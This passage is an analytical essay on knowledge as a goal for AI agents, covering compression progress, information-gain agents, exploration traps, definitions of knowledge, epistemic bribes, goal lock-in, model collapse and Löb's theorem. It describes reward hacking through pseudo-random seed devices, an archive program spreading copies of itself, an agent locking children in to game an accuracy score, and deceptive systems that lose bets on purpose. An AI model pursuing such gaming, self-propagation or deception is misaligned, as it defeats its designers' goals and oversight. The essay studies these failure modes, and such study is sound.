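An observer that sees no pattern in the first thousand decimal digits of π needs about 3,322 bits to store them. If it then recognises π and replaces the digits with a program of, say, 500 bits that computes them, it has made 2,822 bits of progress. Further digits add no progress, because the program already predicts them. Television static adds none either, because no discovery will ever compress it. The measure therefore favours things the observer is just able to learn, and it passes the noise test without a list of hypotheses.

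Csaky (2026), in *Artificial Agency Program*, a working draft of a research agenda, takes this measure as the single core objective of both human and artificial agents and gives a formula for it. Let L(model; data) be the number of bits that the data cost under a model's predictions, which is the logarithmic score from weather forecasting with its sign reversed. The reward at each step is, in simplified notation,

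*r* = L(old model; data) − L(new model; data).

The old and new models are the agent's predictor before and after one update, and both are evaluated on the same data. Csaky then subtracts penalties for observing, acting, computing and remembering. In the draft, Csaky proposes experiments but reports no results.

Yudkowsky found a way for an agent to collect this reward without discovering anything. The agent could build devices that produce complicated data from a short "seed", as a pseudo-random number generator does, and reveal the seed afterwards. He raised this with Schmidhuber after a talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit, according to *Taking the AI's Perspective*, in the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Nate Soares.

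With a seed of 128 bits and a million bits of output, the trick works like this:

1. The device emits its million bits. They look random, so storing them costs a million bits.
2. The device reveals the seed.
3. The agent now needs only the seed, since it already knows how the generator works. The cost falls to 128 bits, and the agent has made 999,872 bits of progress.
4. The agent moves on to the next device, which has a different seed.

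One round produces more compression progress than 350 discoveries of the pattern in π, and a computer could complete many rounds in a second. *Taking the AI's Perspective* uses this example to argue against Schmidhuber's hope that such an AI would value people, but the example also undermines compression progress as a measure of knowledge. The agent's models improve by the stated criterion, yet the only facts it learns are the settings of its own machines.

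Csaky's formula partly avoids the trick, which the draft does not discuss. The formula uses data that come after the update, so the agent earns nothing for a seed that arrives after the data. But a device could reveal its seed first and emit the data later, and the agent might then earn a reward each time its model absorbed a new seed. The costs would discourage this only if the designer set them high enough to outweigh the reward, and the same costs apply to honest research.

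### Whether the trick works on information gain

The counterexample was aimed at compression progress, and what follows about information gain is informal reasoning, not a published result.

An ideal information-gain agent gets very little from such a device. If it knows how the generator works and considers every 128-bit seed equally likely, it starts with 128 bits of uncertainty, which is the most it can expect to gain. Each bit of output rules out about half of the remaining seeds, so after roughly 128 bits it has worked out the seed. It can then predict the rest of the million bits, so it learns nothing from them or from the official announcement of the seed.

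The agent could still build a million devices, but whether it gains information from them depends on where the seeds come from. If the agent chooses the seeds, it already knows them. If the device tosses a fair coin for each bit of the seed, the result is noise, and an agent with the right hypotheses gains nothing. The agent does gain information if the seeds are existing facts it doesn't know, such as the serial numbers in a warehouse. This is not cheating, but the agent values a bit of this information exactly as much as a bit about the laws of physics.

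A program that runs on a real computer is less well protected. It cannot feasibly work out a good generator's seed from the output, so it has to simplify. The most convenient simplification is the one from the maze, which treats the parts of the world as independent. A program that did this with the device's output would count every bit as a separate discovery and record a gain of a million bits per device, even without learning the seed.

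The same gap weakens the argument about the delusion box. Orseau's agent knows in advance what it would put in the box only because it can instantly compute the output of any program it writes. A limited agent could have the box print digits of π that it has not yet computed, and each digit would be new to it. The agent would arguably be learning mathematics, but it would learn nothing about the world outside the box. The protection against self-deception is therefore established only for the ideal agent, and a designer who builds an approximation would have to show that it still holds.

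### Traps and the dangers of exploring

Exploration can also destroy the agent. Orseau and colleagues show that their information-gain agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps, since there is nothing left to learn in them. An agent that only wanted to predict its own future perfectly might instead jump into a pit where nothing ever changes.

A theorem published seven years later seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) consider agents that learn to collect rewards. Such an agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, it eventually does as well as any agent could from the position it has reached. Assuming that the true environment has no "heaven", meaning no way to receive nearly the maximum reward forever, they prove that, with probability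 1, any given event will either happen or become inaccessible to an asymptotically optimal agent. This is the strong version of the theorem, and there is also a slightly weaker one.

If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent will either be destroyed or lose the ability to bring its destruction about. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an agent that can act freely in a dangerous world can normally also destroy itself. The proof has two parts:

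1. The agent must try everything again and again. Suppose it stopped jumping off a certain cliff after the tenth attempt. There is a computable environment that matches everything the agent has seen but pays the maximum reward for ever after the eleventh jump. In that environment the agent would miss the reward, so it would not be asymptotically optimal.
2. Repeated danger adds up. If each attempt destroys the agent with a probability of at least *e*, its chance of surviving *n* attempts is at most (1 − *e*) to the power of *n*. For *e* = 0.001, this is 37% after 1,000 attempts and less than 0.005% after 10,000.

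One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tested it, though it bothered him that he might be missing out.

The theorem is about agents that seek reward, so it does not contradict the 2013 result. Its proof also does not carry over in any obvious way to a pure knowledge-seeker. Step 1 needs an imaginary environment that gives the maximum reward forever, and no environment can keep giving the maximum information to an agent that began with finite uncertainty. But the theorem does cover agents that use knowledge-seeking as a component. BayesExp, for example, normally pursues reward and switches to seeking information whenever the expected gain exceeds a threshold. The threshold shrinks towards zero over time, so the agent keeps returning to explore for smaller and smaller gains. Cohen and colleagues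 show that BayesExp and a similar agent called Inq both end up destroyed or incapacitated, even in a world that offers a heaven.

The pure knowledge-seeker's caution also has limits. Suppose a rover can learn 2 bits by climbing down into a crater, with a 1% chance of never getting out. If it expects to learn 300 bits elsewhere, its expected loss from the descent is 3 bits, so it stays away. If only 100 bits remain elsewhere, the expected loss is 1 bit, so it goes down. If nothing remains to be learned elsewhere, it would go down even if it were certain never to return, provided that it learned the 2 bits before the end. Such an agent can avoid only the traps it suspects, and it avoids them because they would reduce what it can learn later, so it becomes more reckless as it runs out of things to learn.

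Too much suspicion can keep an agent from learning about its environment. Another *AIXIjs* experiment gave a reward-seeking agent a prior that the tiles around it were probably traps. The agent stayed in its corner for the entire run and never learned that the maze was harmless.

Cohen and colleagues propose that the agent leave exploration to a mentor, who may be a person. Their agent, Mentee, hands control to the mentor more often when it expects to gain more information from doing so. They prove that in the long run Mentee collects at least as much reward as the mentor would, while the share of time the mentor is in control falls to zero. This guarantee is weaker than asymptotic optimality, and the mentor must be someone who avoids disasters. Orseau was attracted to knowledge as a goal partly because the agent would need no teacher, and Mentee gives up that advantage.

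### What knowledge is worth when the agent stops

The recent paper *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* extends AIXI from rewards to a wide class of utility functions over histories, including Orseau's Square and Shannon utilities. It proves that an optimal policy exists for every continuous utility function in this class. A designer could therefore replace knowledge with another goal without rebuilding the rest of the theory.

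The extension raises a problem that matters for the rover. Some of the agent's hypothesis programs output a few observations and then nothing more, and no procedure can remove them all. The probabilities of the possible next observations then add up to less than 1. One interpretation is that the missing probability is the agent's chance of dying. Another is that the hypotheses have failed to make a prediction, in which case the agent should treat the future as unknown. The paper finds no strong argument that the missing probability matches a real chance of death, and shows that the two interpretations can lead to different values.

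Under the first interpretation, the designer has to assign a utility to histories that end. An agent that has ruled out nearly every rival theory has a high score. If it keeps that score after it stops, a last experiment that destroys it can be worth running. If the score drops to the minimum, the agent will refuse the experiment and may spend most of its effort on staying in operation.

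## Deciding which information counts as knowledge worth keeping

The archive program needs a rule for deciding which files to copy, since a newly reached machine might contain a weather log, a novel, half a database, a virus and 40,000 holiday photographs. An information-gain agent doesn't need such a rule because it holds its knowledge as probabilities, not files.

### True, believed and justified

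The best-known definition of knowledge, often traced to Plato, is justified true belief. You know that the train leaves at 9:14 if it does leave then, you believe that it does, and you have good grounds, such as the printed timetable. Philosophers meant this definition for people, and it is unclear what "belief" and "justified" mean for a file.

A file has no beliefs, so the "belief" required for knowledge must be someone or something else's. It could be that of whoever wrote the file, but the writer may have been lying, and an automatic weather log has no writer. If it is the reader's, an unread log contains no knowledge until somebody opens it. The most workable choice is probably to say that the program "believes" any statement to which it assigns a probability above a threshold such as 90%. "Justified" could then mean that the file records how somebody arrived at the statement, and that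 this method has usually given correct results. A program can check much of this, for example by comparing a weather station's log with those of neighbouring stations.

In 1963 the philosopher Edmund Gettier showed that a belief can be true and justified but right only by luck. An archive would run into similar cases. Suppose a weather station has logged the noon temperature correctly on 3,000 days. Yesterday its thermometer jammed at 12 degrees, and today, when the log again reads 12, the temperature happens to be 12. The program's belief about today's temperature is true, and the 3,000 correct readings give it excellent grounds for that belief. Most people would still deny that the program knows the temperature, because the log would have read 12 even in a heatwave.

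Suppose a station's thermometer has jammed but happens to show the correct temperature, and a program archives the reading. The stored reading is true, so it does no harm today, but the program will count it as another success and give slightly more weight to tomorrow's reading. One common solution is to count a belief as knowledge only if it comes from a reliable process. However, whether the process is reliable depends on how it is described. The station's thermometer is very reliable over its whole record, but since it jammed it has been right only by accident. Both descriptions fit, and the program has no reason to use the narrower one unless it has already detected signs of the jam.

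Whether a person knows something may also depend on what that person is about to do. Weatherson argues in *Knowledge* (2024) that people lose knowledge in long-odds situations, and often when checking before acting would be trivial. A hiker with an old atlas may know the height of Everest well enough to bet a euro on it at even odds. On this view, she may no longer know it if she has to risk 1,000 euros to win one, although the atlas is the same. An archive that followed Weatherson could not permanently label a file "knowledge", so it would have to store the evidence and let each reader decide.

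### Looking for knowledge in a physical system

Alex Flint (2021), in *The accumulation of knowledge*, a series of posts on the AI Alignment Forum, leaves believers out of the definition of knowledge. He asks what it means, at the level of physics, to claim that knowledge is accumulating in a particular region of a closed system.

He gives a practical reason in the discussion below *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge* (2021). If his robot vacuum cleaner had unexpectedly developed a sophisticated understanding of human psychology, he might want to switch it off, but he would worry less if it had only recorded some videos of people. He also wants to determine what the machine knows by examining its insides, since a deceptive system could lie about its knowledge or lose bets on purpose to seem ignorant.

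A region can gain knowledge without coming to look more like the world around it. A paper chart looks like the coastline, but a ship's computer can steer just as well by the same chart stored as zeros and ones, which looks nothing like a coast. Resemblance is the simplest test for knowledge, but an archive that used it would keep photographs and discard databases.

Mutual information works with any format. It measures how much learning the state of one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

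I(X; Y) = Ent(X) + Ent(Y) − Ent(X, Y),

where Ent(X, Y) is the entropy of the two things taken together. If a lost key is equally likely to be in any of eight drawers, its position has an entropy of 3 bits. A note that always names the right drawer has 3 bits of mutual information with the key's position, whatever language or code it is in.

Flint's counterexample is a rock. Light from the surroundings disturbs electrons in the rock's surface, so its microscopic state gradually comes to contain a great deal of information about the world. One commenter, duck_master, accepted that the rock has knowledge. Flint replied that he was looking for information that an AI could act on. The commenter then illustrated the difference with a computer that stores only cryptographic hashes of what it observes, which are short fingerprints that nobody can feasibly turn back into the original. Its memory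 would depend closely on the world, but no one could use it. Much the same would be true of an archive of encrypted disks whose keys were lost.

One way to exclude the rock is to count only stable, high-level states, such as the zeros and ones in a computer, and ignore the electrons underneath. Flint objects that a video camera would then accumulate much more knowledge than a person, who is far better at building models and acting on them. A year of car park footage at one megabit per second takes up about 4 terabytes, while a physics textbook fits into a few megabytes, so an archive using this measure would keep the footage over the textbook.

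### Whether knowledge has to be used

Flint's *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* (2021) tries to define knowledge by its effect on what an agent does. In one example, a computer searches the sky for a satellite and has enough power to send it only one message. At the start, the computer has a fair chance of success wherever the satellite is, because it can still look. Just before it transmits, it will succeed only if the satellite is where it has calculated. Gathering knowledge has made the computer more dependent on the world being a particular way.

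Flint proposes measuring an agent's knowledge by how much worse it performs when its environment is suddenly swapped for another, averaged over many similar environments. In one example, a go-kart uses a camera to plan its turns. As it enters a right-hand bend, the experimenter freezes the world and swaps in a left-hand bend. The kart has already begun to steer right, so it might take 8 seconds instead of the 5 it would have needed with a normal approach, a loss of 3 seconds. Another kart drives straight until it hits a wall and then corrects its course. If it needs 12 seconds with or without the swap, its loss is zero. Adding a hard drive that records everything would not change that, so the measure solves the problem of the video camera, which stores information without acting on it.

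It may also count things that are not knowledge, such as tyre wear. A kart that has spent a month on right-hand bends will have unevenly worn tyres, so it will do worse on a left-hand circuit than a kart that spent the month there.

Flint rejects the measure for a different reason. He imagines a ship that charts a coastline and sinks before anyone uses the chart. The measure is zero because no action ever depends on the chart, yet anyone aboard would have seen an accurate map taking shape. One could reply that the knowledge might have been useful if the ship had survived. Flint answers with a ship that is unknowingly heading into a storm certain to destroy it, and that still seems to gather knowledge until it sinks.

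Like the ship, the archive program usually holds information that, for the most part, will never guide anyone's action. If it required evidence of use before keeping a file, it would have to discard nearly everything. It could also make any file pass this test by basing its own behaviour on the file, for example by using the digits in an old temperature log to choose its next server.

Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, suggests that we call the chart knowledge because we expect the agents around it to be able to read maps. This fits the archive better, but the program would then need a model of its future readers, since a chart of reefs is more useful to a sailor than to an astronomer. One reader doubted that knowledge could be defined well without reference to a goal. Flint agreed that knowledge exists with respect to a goal, but asked whether there is really no objective difference between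 an ordinary rock from space and an alien artifact inscribed with deep facts about the universe, designed so that any intelligent species could decode it. He ended the series without a definition that satisfied him.

### Information that keeps itself in existence

Karl Popper held that books contain objective knowledge whether or not anyone knows what is in them. One of his examples was a table of logarithms that a computer prints and no one ever opens.

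The physicist David Deutsch, who builds on Popper, gives a physical criterion for knowledge in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). In a passage quoted in Nat Eliason's reading notes, Deutsch defines knowledge as information that, once it exists in a suitable environment, tends to cause itself to remain there. He says that brains and DNA can in principle store any kind of information, but that they evolved to store this kind. He thinks knowledge is very unlikely to arise except through evolution or thought, both of which correct errors. He adds that good adaptations and good explanations are both hard to vary, because most changes that affect how well they work make them worse.

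Genes are the standard example. The investor Naval Ravikant said in an interview with Deutsch that successful genes contain a lot of knowledge and get themselves replicated. A gene for a bird's wing contains information about air, although no bird has a belief about air. An engineering manual can survive similarly, because people keep copying it as long as the bridges built with it stay up.

A computer virus also seems to qualify, because it causes itself to remain on unprotected machines, most random changes to its code would break it, and somebody had to work out how to write it. The virus does contain a kind of knowledge about how to get copied on those machines. But an archive that accepted it on these grounds would be collecting viruses for their success at spreading.

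A false rumour is harder to classify. Suppose a story about poisoned sweets circulates for decades, although no one has ever found a poisoned sweet. Nobody could learn anything about sweets from it, but its survival reflects something real about what frightens parents. Deutsch could reply that rumours are easy to vary, since the story would spread just as well if the sweets were apples. That would rule out the details as knowledge, but the story's frightening core, a stranger who harms children, is hard to replace without losing the audience. Deutsch distinguishes ideas that survive because they withstand criticism from ideas that survive by disabling people's ability to criticise them. The distinction is sensible, but to apply it the program would have to tell good criticism from bad, so it could no longer identify knowledge by persistence alone.

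By this definition, the archive program is itself knowledge, because its code causes itself to remain in existence by copying itself to new machines. A version that spreads more aggressively also qualifies more strongly than one that spreads cautiously.

### Why counting truths rewards trivial ones

Suppose the designer gives up on a general definition and rewards the program for each true statement it stores. The program can fill its disks with sums, and it can also combine statements it already has. Joining statements with "and" turns 10 independent truths into 1,023 different statements, including the original 10, and turns 20 into more than a million.

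The designer could refuse to reward any statement that follows from others in the archive. This would exclude the sums, but also the rest of mathematics. Fermat's last theorem follows from the standard axioms, so an agent would get no reward for adding the theorem or its proof to an archive that already held the axioms. A proof is valuable because it shows people a consequence they could not see before, and people differ in which consequences they can see.

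Counting bits does not help either, because a long record of coin tosses contains far more bits than the basic equations of physics. Flint raised the same difficulty in his discussion with readers when he asked why a description of the laws of physics lets someone change their surroundings but a random string does not.

Epistemologists call this the problem of trivial truths. Many hold that inquiry aims at believing truths and avoiding falsehoods. Ernest Sosa imagined someone at the beach who scoops a handful of sand and counts the grains. The person gains a new true belief, but it is hard to see what good it does. Jonathan Kvanvig defended even pointless truths because a being with perfect knowledge would know them too.

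A person could accept Kvanvig's view and still never count grains of sand, because life is short and other truths matter more. A program cannot rely on these limits. If a sum is worth a millionth of a medical discovery, a program that writes out a million sums per second earns as much reward as it would for making a discovery every second. Lowering the value of a sum only delays the problem. The designer could cap the reward for each subject, but would then have to divide knowledge into subjects and decide how much each is worth.

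The alternative is to weight truths by their importance, most obviously by how much they interest people. Alvin Goldman measures the value of beliefs by how well they answer questions that interest someone. Nobody asks how many grains are in the handful, so knowing the number has no value on this measure. But people have different interests. A child may care more about dinosaurs than about tax law, and a program that weighted questions by how many people ask them would store more about celebrities than about rare diseases. The program would also have a reason to get people to ask about what it already knows, for instance by running a lottery based on digits it has stored.

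Explanatory power seems a more objective measure of a statement's worth, but the result depends on what else is in the archive. Suppose the program scores each statement by how many others it helps derive. Newton's law of gravitation, which accounts for tides, falling apples and the orbits of planets, would score highly in a collection of astronomical tables and poorly in a collection of court records. The program could also inflate a theory's score by storing millions of routine pendulum measurements for it to explain. Isolated facts that explain almost nothing would score poorly even though they can matter enormously, such as the position of an unexploded bomb.

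A program could decide what to keep by asking what people need. Philip Kitcher compares science to mapmaking, where no map shows everything and a good one shows what its users need. A program could estimate need from downloads or citations, but these measure only present demand. Gregor Mendel published his experiments on peas in 1866, and biologists made almost no use of them until 1900. An archive that dropped unused papers after 30 years would have discarded this early work in genetics in 1896, four years before biologists took it up. A designer who wants to protect such papers has to decide how much weight to give future readers relative to present ones. Instructions for making a nerve agent are also useful to some people, so a designer who wants to exclude them has to judge which uses are good.

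Truth appealed to designers as a goal because nobody would have to rank human concerns first. But each of these weights requires such a ranking. A designer could reasonably choose a weight, but would have to defend it as a choice about what matters.

### Denying one truth to gain ten

Even with a fixed list of equally important statements, a program that maximises accuracy may have to give up one truth to gain another. Hilary Greaves's "Epistemic Decision Theory" (2013) contains the best-known example. Emily is walking through a garden and sees a child playing on the grass. Ten more children are in a summerhouse. They can read Emily's mind, and in a minute each will come out with probability 1 − *x*/2, where *x* is her credence, or degree of belief, that a child is on the grass now.

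Measure her inaccuracy with the Brier score, adding up the penalties for all eleven children. If her credence for each summerhouse child matches that child's actual chance of coming out, her expected total is

(1 − *x*)² + 10 × (*x*/2) × (1 − *x*/2) = 1 + 3*x* − 1.5*x*².

This rises steadily as *x* goes from 0 to 1:

| Emily's credence in the child on the grass | Chance that each other child comes out | Penalty for the child on the grass | Expected penalty for the other ten | Total |
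|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.875 | 2.125 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With *n* children in the summerhouse, Emily's penalty is *n*/4 if she believes that the child in front of her is there, and 1 if she is certain that the child is not. She therefore does best by adopting the false belief when the summerhouse holds five or more children.

A program that maintains an archive could face this kind of offer even without mind-reading children. A data broker might give the program access to ten accurate databases on condition that it marks a true report of the broker's own data leak as false. If it accepted, the program would lose one correct entry and gain millions.

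In *Accuracy and the Imps*, Joyce and Weatherson (2019) reply that Greaves's arithmetic leaves out most of what Emily believes. If she is certain that the first child is absent and that the second will come out, she is also certain that "either both are outside or neither is" is false. But her denial that the first child is there makes that statement true. Joyce and Weatherson therefore count every statement one can build from the eleven.

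Eleven children, each outside or not, allow 2¹¹ = 2,048 complete situations. Before the bribe, Emily spreads her credence evenly over the 1,024 that include the child on the grass. Only one situation is the real one, so her squared errors add up to

1,023 × (1/1,024)² + (1,023/1,024)² = 1,023/1,024,

or just under 1. After the bribe she is certain of a false situation and gives the real one no chance, so her errors add up to 1 + 1 = 2. Joyce and Weatherson prove that counting all the compound statements gives the same ranking, which makes the bribe about twice as inaccurate as honesty. Emily would in fact be completely wrong about half of all these statements, the worst result possible for someone whose credences obey the laws of probability.

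They support the wider count with a weather forecast. Ankita expects one storm this week, with a 75% chance that it comes on Wednesday and a 25% chance that it comes on Thursday. Bojan gives every day a 0% chance of rain. The storm comes on Thursday. Scored day by day, Bojan's penalty is 1 and Ankita's is 0.75² + 0.75² = 1.125, so Bojan scores better even though only Ankita expected a storm. The daily score doesn't measure whether they correctly predicted that there would be a storm at all.

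This reply is a problem for anyone worried about trivial truths, because it depends on giving full weight to an enormous number of compound statements, nearly all of which no one would want to consider. If the designer cares only about the eleven plain statements, the totals are again 2.5 and 1. Joyce and Weatherson accept that a person might have practical reasons for such a trade but deny that it could improve the person's beliefs as beliefs.

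They also concede that other bribes remain possible. Suppose Ankita has a credence of 0.9 in one statement and 0.5 in another, both equal to the true chances. If she raises her credence in the first to 0.91, the second is certain to be true and she will know it. The change adds 0.0001 to her expected penalty for the first statement and removes 0.25 from her expected penalty for the second.

Selim Berker would refuse all such trades. He holds that whether a belief is good does not depend on how it affects the truth of other beliefs. Joyce and Weatherson think this rule forbids too much. Suppose Bojan gives a credence of 0.4 to rain next week and 0.4 to no rain. His average penalty for inaccuracy is (0.4² + 0.6²)/2 = 0.26 whether or not it rains, and it would fall to 0.25 if he changed both credences to 0.5. But one credence would become less accurate, so Berker's rule would appear to forbid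 this obvious correction to Bojan's incoherent beliefs.

Konek and Levinstein's *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory* keeps accuracy as the standard but applies it differently to beliefs and actions. It borrows an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If butter is on the list and the man takes margarine, he has made a mistake in shopping. If the detective writes "butter" when he takes margarine, the mistake is in her record, and she has to correct it to match what he took. An action is good if it changes the world in the desired way, whereas a belief is good if it fits the world as it is. After accepting the bribe, Emily would know that a different set of beliefs, including the belief that the child is on the grass, was more accurate than her own, so she would be irrational to hold the beliefs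 she has.

This is a convincing account of what Emily should believe, but it gives the archive program no reason to refuse. Konek and Levinstein say that taking the bribe is still Emily's best choice if all she wants is accuracy. Joyce and Weatherson also decline to defend anyone who would be deliberately inaccurate now to be more accurate tomorrow. An agent whose utility is the accuracy of its archive chooses actions by their effects, so it is the kind of agent that both replies set aside.

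A designer could have one component judge each statement only on the evidence, much as LawZero intends for its estimator, and a separate component act without being able to change those judgments. In Emily's garden, such a program would correctly record the child on the grass and expect a penalty of 2.5 for the ten children in the summerhouse. But if it were still rewarded for accuracy, it could do better than Emily's bribe by locking the summerhouse door. None of the ten could then come out, so its penalty would be zero.

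## Preserving knowledge through copies and successors

Once the archive program has decided what to keep, it has to make the collection outlast the machines that hold it. It can keep the text but lose the ability to use it. In 1986 the BBC published a survey of British life on laser discs, and by 2002 hardly any working machine could read them, although scholars could still read the Domesday Book of 1086, which had inspired the project. The program can also lose the standard it used to accept a statement. If it keeps a table of drug doses but drops the note that they come from a trial of twelve healthy adults, it may recommend those doses for children.

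What is at risk depends on how the program continues itself:

| Way of continuing | Stored text | Ability to use it | Standard for accepting statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Stays the same | Depends on machines and readers, which change | Stays the same, including its mistakes |
| New model trained on the old one's output | Loses rare details first | Survives for common questions | Drifts, because the new model infers it from examples |
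| Successor with different code | Depends on what the new code keeps | Can improve | Can change without anyone noticing |

### Copying without errors

Stored bits occasionally flip by accident. The simplest protection is to keep several copies, compare them regularly, and overwrite any bit that disagrees with the majority. Suppose each bit in each copy has a 1% chance of flipping within a year, which is far worse than on real disks. With three copies, the majority is wrong about a given bit with probability

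3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003.

With five copies, the figure is about 0.00001. If the program kept 31 copies of a one-terabyte archive and repaired them once a year, the chance of even one wrong bit after a million years would be roughly 1 in 50,000.

Better error-correcting codes need much less space. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, point out that a small constant multiple of extra storage can make the error rate arbitrarily low for long messages. Redundancy can also protect calculations if a computer runs each step on several pieces of hardware and passes on the most common result.

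These figures assume that errors occur independently. A fire would destroy all 31 copies if they were in one building, so the program has to spread them out. Only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action can then destroy the collection.

### The argument for lock-in

Finnveden and colleagues apply this to goals as well as data. They call an important feature of the long-run future "locked in" at a certain time if people were uncertain before then how it would turn out, and far fewer outcomes remain likely afterwards. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do every relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as any person, would make it feasible to lock in many different goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. The argument has three steps:

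1. Error correction preserves a detailed description of the goal. An institution could even store it as a mind that answers questions about new situations. Nobody can ask the writers of the Bible what they would have thought of a new technology, but such a mind could give an opinion.
2. AI systems carry out the goal. They need not age or die, and designers might be able to build them without the competing desires that people have.
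3. An institution with uncontested military and economic power prevents anyone from overthrowing it.

Finnveden and colleagues consider the first and third steps solid but are less sure of the second, because they cannot rule out every way a goal might drift. They are most confident about an institution that lasts millions of years on Earth, since it could stop changing. They claim only that lock-in would be feasible, not likely. The archive program on its own would also fail the third step, because it could not stop people from deleting it.

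The second step is difficult because error correction protects only against accidental changes. If learning something shifts the program's goal, the hardware will preserve the new goal just as reliably. This could happen in a system whose goals are mixed up with its habits of thought, as people's seem to be. Finnveden and colleagues suggest several precautions. For an important decision, the institution could start fresh copies of the original system, give them the evidence in different orders, and let them compare conclusions. It could also test experienced systems continually, or refuse to consider arguments that cause lasting disagreement. In the extreme case, it could halt philosophy and technology altogether.

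An agent whose goal is knowledge can hardly use the extreme version, because it would have to stop learning to preserve that goal. Fresh copies are more suitable because the judge stays the same while the collection of knowledge grows. But a judge that knows only the science of 2026 would need a very long briefing before it could assess a claim made in 2526, and whoever wrote the briefing could influence the verdict.

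### A faithful archive keeps its mistakes

The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" has no meaning. It arose when software scanned a 1950s paper and read across two columns, joining "vegetative" in one to "electron microscopy" in the other. The phrase later appeared in new scientific papers, partly through a translation error, and in 2025 researchers in Australia found that language models such as GPT-3 reproduced it. Perfect copying of the scanned text would have preserved the phrase along with the paper's real findings.

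The program could review its entries, but reviewers make mistakes too. Say that 10% of the entries are false, and that each year a review corrects 5% of the false entries and spoils 0.1% of the true ones. The false share *e* settles where the two effects balance:

0.05 × *e* = 0.001 × (1 − *e*), so *e* = 0.001/0.051, or about 2%.

The review greatly improves this archive, but it would damage one that started with only 1% false entries. To tell which kind of archive it had, the program would have to know its own error rate.

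A safer method is to never overwrite anything. The program stores "this paper contained this phrase" as a permanent record, and separately keeps its current verdict on the phrase, the reasons for it, and a list of the entries that depend on it. The record remains true even when the verdict changes. LawZero similarly attaches every statement to its source. A later program that finds the scanning error can undo its effects, and one that wrongly "corrects" a true statement does no permanent damage.

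The standard for reaching verdicts is harder to handle. Forbidding all changes would make any flaw permanent, but if every copy may change the standard, later copies might stop collecting knowledge. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could be stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. The archive could similarly fix a procedure for revising its standard. A vote among its own copies would be a poor choice because identical programs share every blind spot and will vote the same way. The vote needs members who reason differently, and exact copying is meant to prevent such differences.

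### When each copy learns from the last

The program could train a new model on the old model's output instead of copying its own files. A model is more useful than files because it can answer questions, but repeatedly training new models on the output of earlier ones can cause model collapse, in which each generation loses some of the variety in the original data. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described the effect in *Nature* in 2024.

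The simplest example uses a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution. Imagine that adult heights average 170 cm, with a standard deviation of 10 cm:

1. The first model measures 100 people, and stores only their average and their variance (the average squared distance from that average).
2. It then invents 100 heights from the bell curve with those two values.
3. The second model sees only the invented heights, calculates its own average and variance, and invents 100 more. Every later model does the same.

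A sample lies slightly closer to its own average than to the true one, so the measured variance is on average 1 − 1/100, or 99%, of the variance it came from. After 100 generations the expected variance is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

of the original, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 6 cm. A few lucky chains pull this average up, and in half of them less than about 13% of the variance remains. The centre wanders as well, typically by about 8 cm. The last model has therefore usually lost the very short people or the very tall ones, and often both. Statisticians can correct the formula so that the expected variance stays constant, but in a typical chain it still shrinks towards zero.

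Shumailov and colleagues also retrained a small language model over several generations, each on text produced by the one before. They gave each generation a passage about medieval church towers to continue, and the ninth produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

These chains throw away the old data at every step. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues studied what happens if each generation keeps the original data and adds the new output to it. They proved that in linear regression, a simple statistical model, the error then stays below a fixed limit. When new data replaces the old, the part of the error that comes from noise in the data is 100 times as large after 100 generations as after one, but when the data accumulates, it is never more than about 1.64 times as large. They found the same pattern in experiments with models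 of text, images and molecules.

The bell curve gives a similar result. If each model learns from the original 100 heights and all the invented ones, the expected variance never falls below about 98% of the original, and the centre typically moves by only about 1 cm. Later generations still learn nothing new about people's heights, because their only real information comes from the first 100 people.

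The archive program can therefore retrain itself safely only if it keeps exact copies of the original material and can tell them apart from its own writing. Telling them apart is becoming harder on the internet, where AI systems write whole encyclopedias, such as xAI's Grokipedia.

### Trusting a successor's proofs

The program may also try to replace its own reasoning code with faster code. It could test the new code on examples, but even a tiny chance of missing a fatal mistake adds up over thousands of rewrites, just as repeated danger does for an exploring agent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, therefore consider using proofs. If the axioms are true, everything that follows from them is also true, no matter how many rewrites there are.

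In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, Schmidhuber describes his Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003. It may rewrite any part of its code, including the part that searches for proofs, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is useful by its own utility function.

The difficulty is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. If a theory able to express arithmetic proves "if S has a proof, then S is true", it also proves S itself. The proof resembles Tarski's:

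1. Assume that the theory proves: if S has a proof, then S.
2. The construction behind Tarski's sentence L also yields a sentence K that is equivalent to "if K has a proof, then S".
3. Suppose that K has a proof. The theory then proves "if K has a proof, then S". It can also confirm that K has a proof, because checking a proof is a calculation, so it proves S. The theory can carry out this whole argument itself, and concludes: if K has a proof, then S has a proof.
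4. Steps 1 and 3 together give: if K has a proof, then S.
5. This is exactly what K states, so the theory has now proved K.
6. The theory can confirm that K has a proof, and by step 4 it proves S.

Therefore, if a theory can prove the statement "if S is provable in this theory, then S is true", it can also prove S. When S is "0 = 1", this means that a consistent theory cannot prove its own consistency.

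Now suppose the archive program acts only when a theory T proves that the action keeps the archive intact. The program is to build a faster successor that follows the same rule. It cannot check the successor's future proofs one by one, because the successor is meant to find proofs that the old program cannot. It needs the general principle that whenever T proves an action keeps the archive intact, the action does so. But by Löb's theorem, if T proved this principle for every action, T would also prove that every action keeps the archive intact, including erasing all the disks.

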